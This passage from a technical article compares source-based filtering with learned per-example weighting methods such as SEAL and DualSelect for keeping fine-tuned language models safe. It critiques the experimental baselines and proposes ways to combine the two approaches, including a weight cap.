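SEAL improved safety more than random selection did, and adding safety examples directly improved it further. But the "safe" validation set in this test was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca, so the outer objective rewarded resemblance to the dataset that supplied the harmless part of RedOrca. That part makes up 80% of the pool, the same share that SEAL kept. A source filter that dropped the red-teaming data would have removed all the potentially unsafe exchanges without any training, but Shen and colleagues did not include this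 baseline. The result therefore shows that learned weights can help when source labels are missing, but not that they are better than using the labels.

Another experiment with SEAL suggests that using less data can itself protect safety. When Merlinite-7B was fine-tuned on 20% of RedOrca, random selection improved the safety score by 15.2 points and SEAL's selections improved it by 14.2 and 14.5. At 80%, SEAL's selections improved it by 15.7 and 19.1 points, compared with 5.0 for random selection. Learning the weights took 14 or 20 hours, depending on the proxy model, while ordinary fine-tuning on all the data took 16. With a harmless fine-tuning dataset and another model, SEAL's average gain over ordinary fine-tuning was only 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 for random selection.

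Newer methods have done better than SEAL on the same data. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested SEAL on three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its average safety score was 64% to 65%, compared with 56% to 57% for random selection and 77% to 82% for two methods published in 2026. Every method kept 90% of the training tokens, which may have put SEAL at a disadvantage if it needed to remove more.

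The paper's own method, DualSelect, scored 84% to 88%. In each pass through the data, it picks new safety examples, favouring those that conflict most with what the model is learning, and also trains on them. On the 8-billion-parameter model, DualSelect scored 88.0% and the best fixed choice of safety examples scored 84.5%. A fixed validation set may therefore miss some of the risks that a particular fine-tuning dataset creates.

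Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, found that SEAL's weights were also very uneven, with 5% of the examples in SEAL's own data holding 42% of the weight. They added an entropy penalty, which reduced this share to 13%, and tested the new version on a pool of answers to patients' questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had revised 20,000 of these answers for safety, and the other 5,000 were original answers that it had rated high-risk. Each selection method kept 80% of the pool.

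After training, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe responses to 69.3% of test questions with the new method, 64.7% with SEAL, 62.9% with random selection and 57.3% with the whole pool. Random selection should leave the proportion of risky answers in the training data about the same, so its 5.6-point lead over the whole pool probably reflects chance or the smaller amount of training. That lead is larger than the new method's 4.6-point lead over SEAL, and the experiments used a single random seed.

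The test also has the same weakness as SEAL's. GPT-5.6 Sol had revised the validation answers using the same instructions, although clinicians then reviewed those answers. The algorithm could therefore have done well by detecting the model's writing style. A filter that kept only revised answers would also have removed all 5,000 originals.

### Ways to combine the two approaches

The simplest way to combine source rules with learned weights is to apply permissions and prohibitions first, then learn weights for the remaining data. The developer should also remove forbidden text from the validation set and from any proxy model's training data, because it could still influence the weights there.

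The Apertus team similarly excluded barred text, but it chose among the permitted datasets partly by training small models on candidate mixes, not by learning weights. The first trials included barred pages, so the team later repeated most of them with larger models and all the exclusions in place. Anyone who learns weights before applying exclusions should likewise relearn them afterward, because an example's best weight depends on the other training data.

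A second combination sets the total weight of each source and lets the algorithm redistribute it among that source's examples:

wᵢ = source share × rᵢ / (sum of r over all examples in that source)

Here rᵢ is a learned correction for example i. The developer can set the source shares by hand or learn them with the source-weight objective that Verma and colleagues start from. Suppose the 900 web pages in the earlier example have half the total weight, and the algorithm gives 300 of them a correction of 2 and the other 600 a correction of 0.5. The 300 pages then get a weight of about 0.0011 each and the other 600 about 0.0003 each, but the web's total share is still one half, so errors in the corrections can't remove a whole language or source.

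In the medical experiment by Shi and colleagues, the ratio of safety-oriented data to unscreened medical answers had a much larger effect than the choice of selection method. As the safety-oriented share of training rose from zero to 100%, Llama's rate of safe responses rose from 38.0% to 74.7%. Its score for medical ability was highest at a share of 50%.

A third safeguard is a cap on every weight. If the weights of n examples sum to 1 and none exceeds c/n, the sum of their squares is at most c/n, so the effective sample size is at least n/c. Capping each weight at twice its value under equal weighting therefore guarantees an effective sample size of at least half the dataset. SEAL's weights had an effective sample size of 21% of the dataset.

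The cap also limits ten poisoned documents in a million to at most 0.002% of the weight. The algorithm therefore can't amplify them much, but they may do damage even at their original share. A tight cap is a disadvantage when most of the data is bad. If only a tenth of the labels are correct, as in Ivanova and Ablin's test with handwritten digits, a cap of twice the equal weight leaves at least 80% of the weight on wrong labels.

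### When each approach is preferable

Developers should use source rules to decide whether they have permission to use data when the source settles that question, and should also search the text for private details and republished copies. Source rules are also the better choice when a source's content is nearly all good or nearly all bad, or when the developer has no validation set that represents the intended use. For a developer with a handful of labelled sources of mixed quality and a few hundred validation examples, a tuned mixing ratio is a sensible default.

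Learned weights for individual examples are most promising when labels are missing or uninformative, quality varies widely within sources, and the developer has a clear target and will reuse the weights. A large pool of permitted synthetic data of uneven quality meets most of these conditions. Even then, the developer should compare the learned weights with a tuned ratio on a separate test set, because the ratio may provide most of the benefit.
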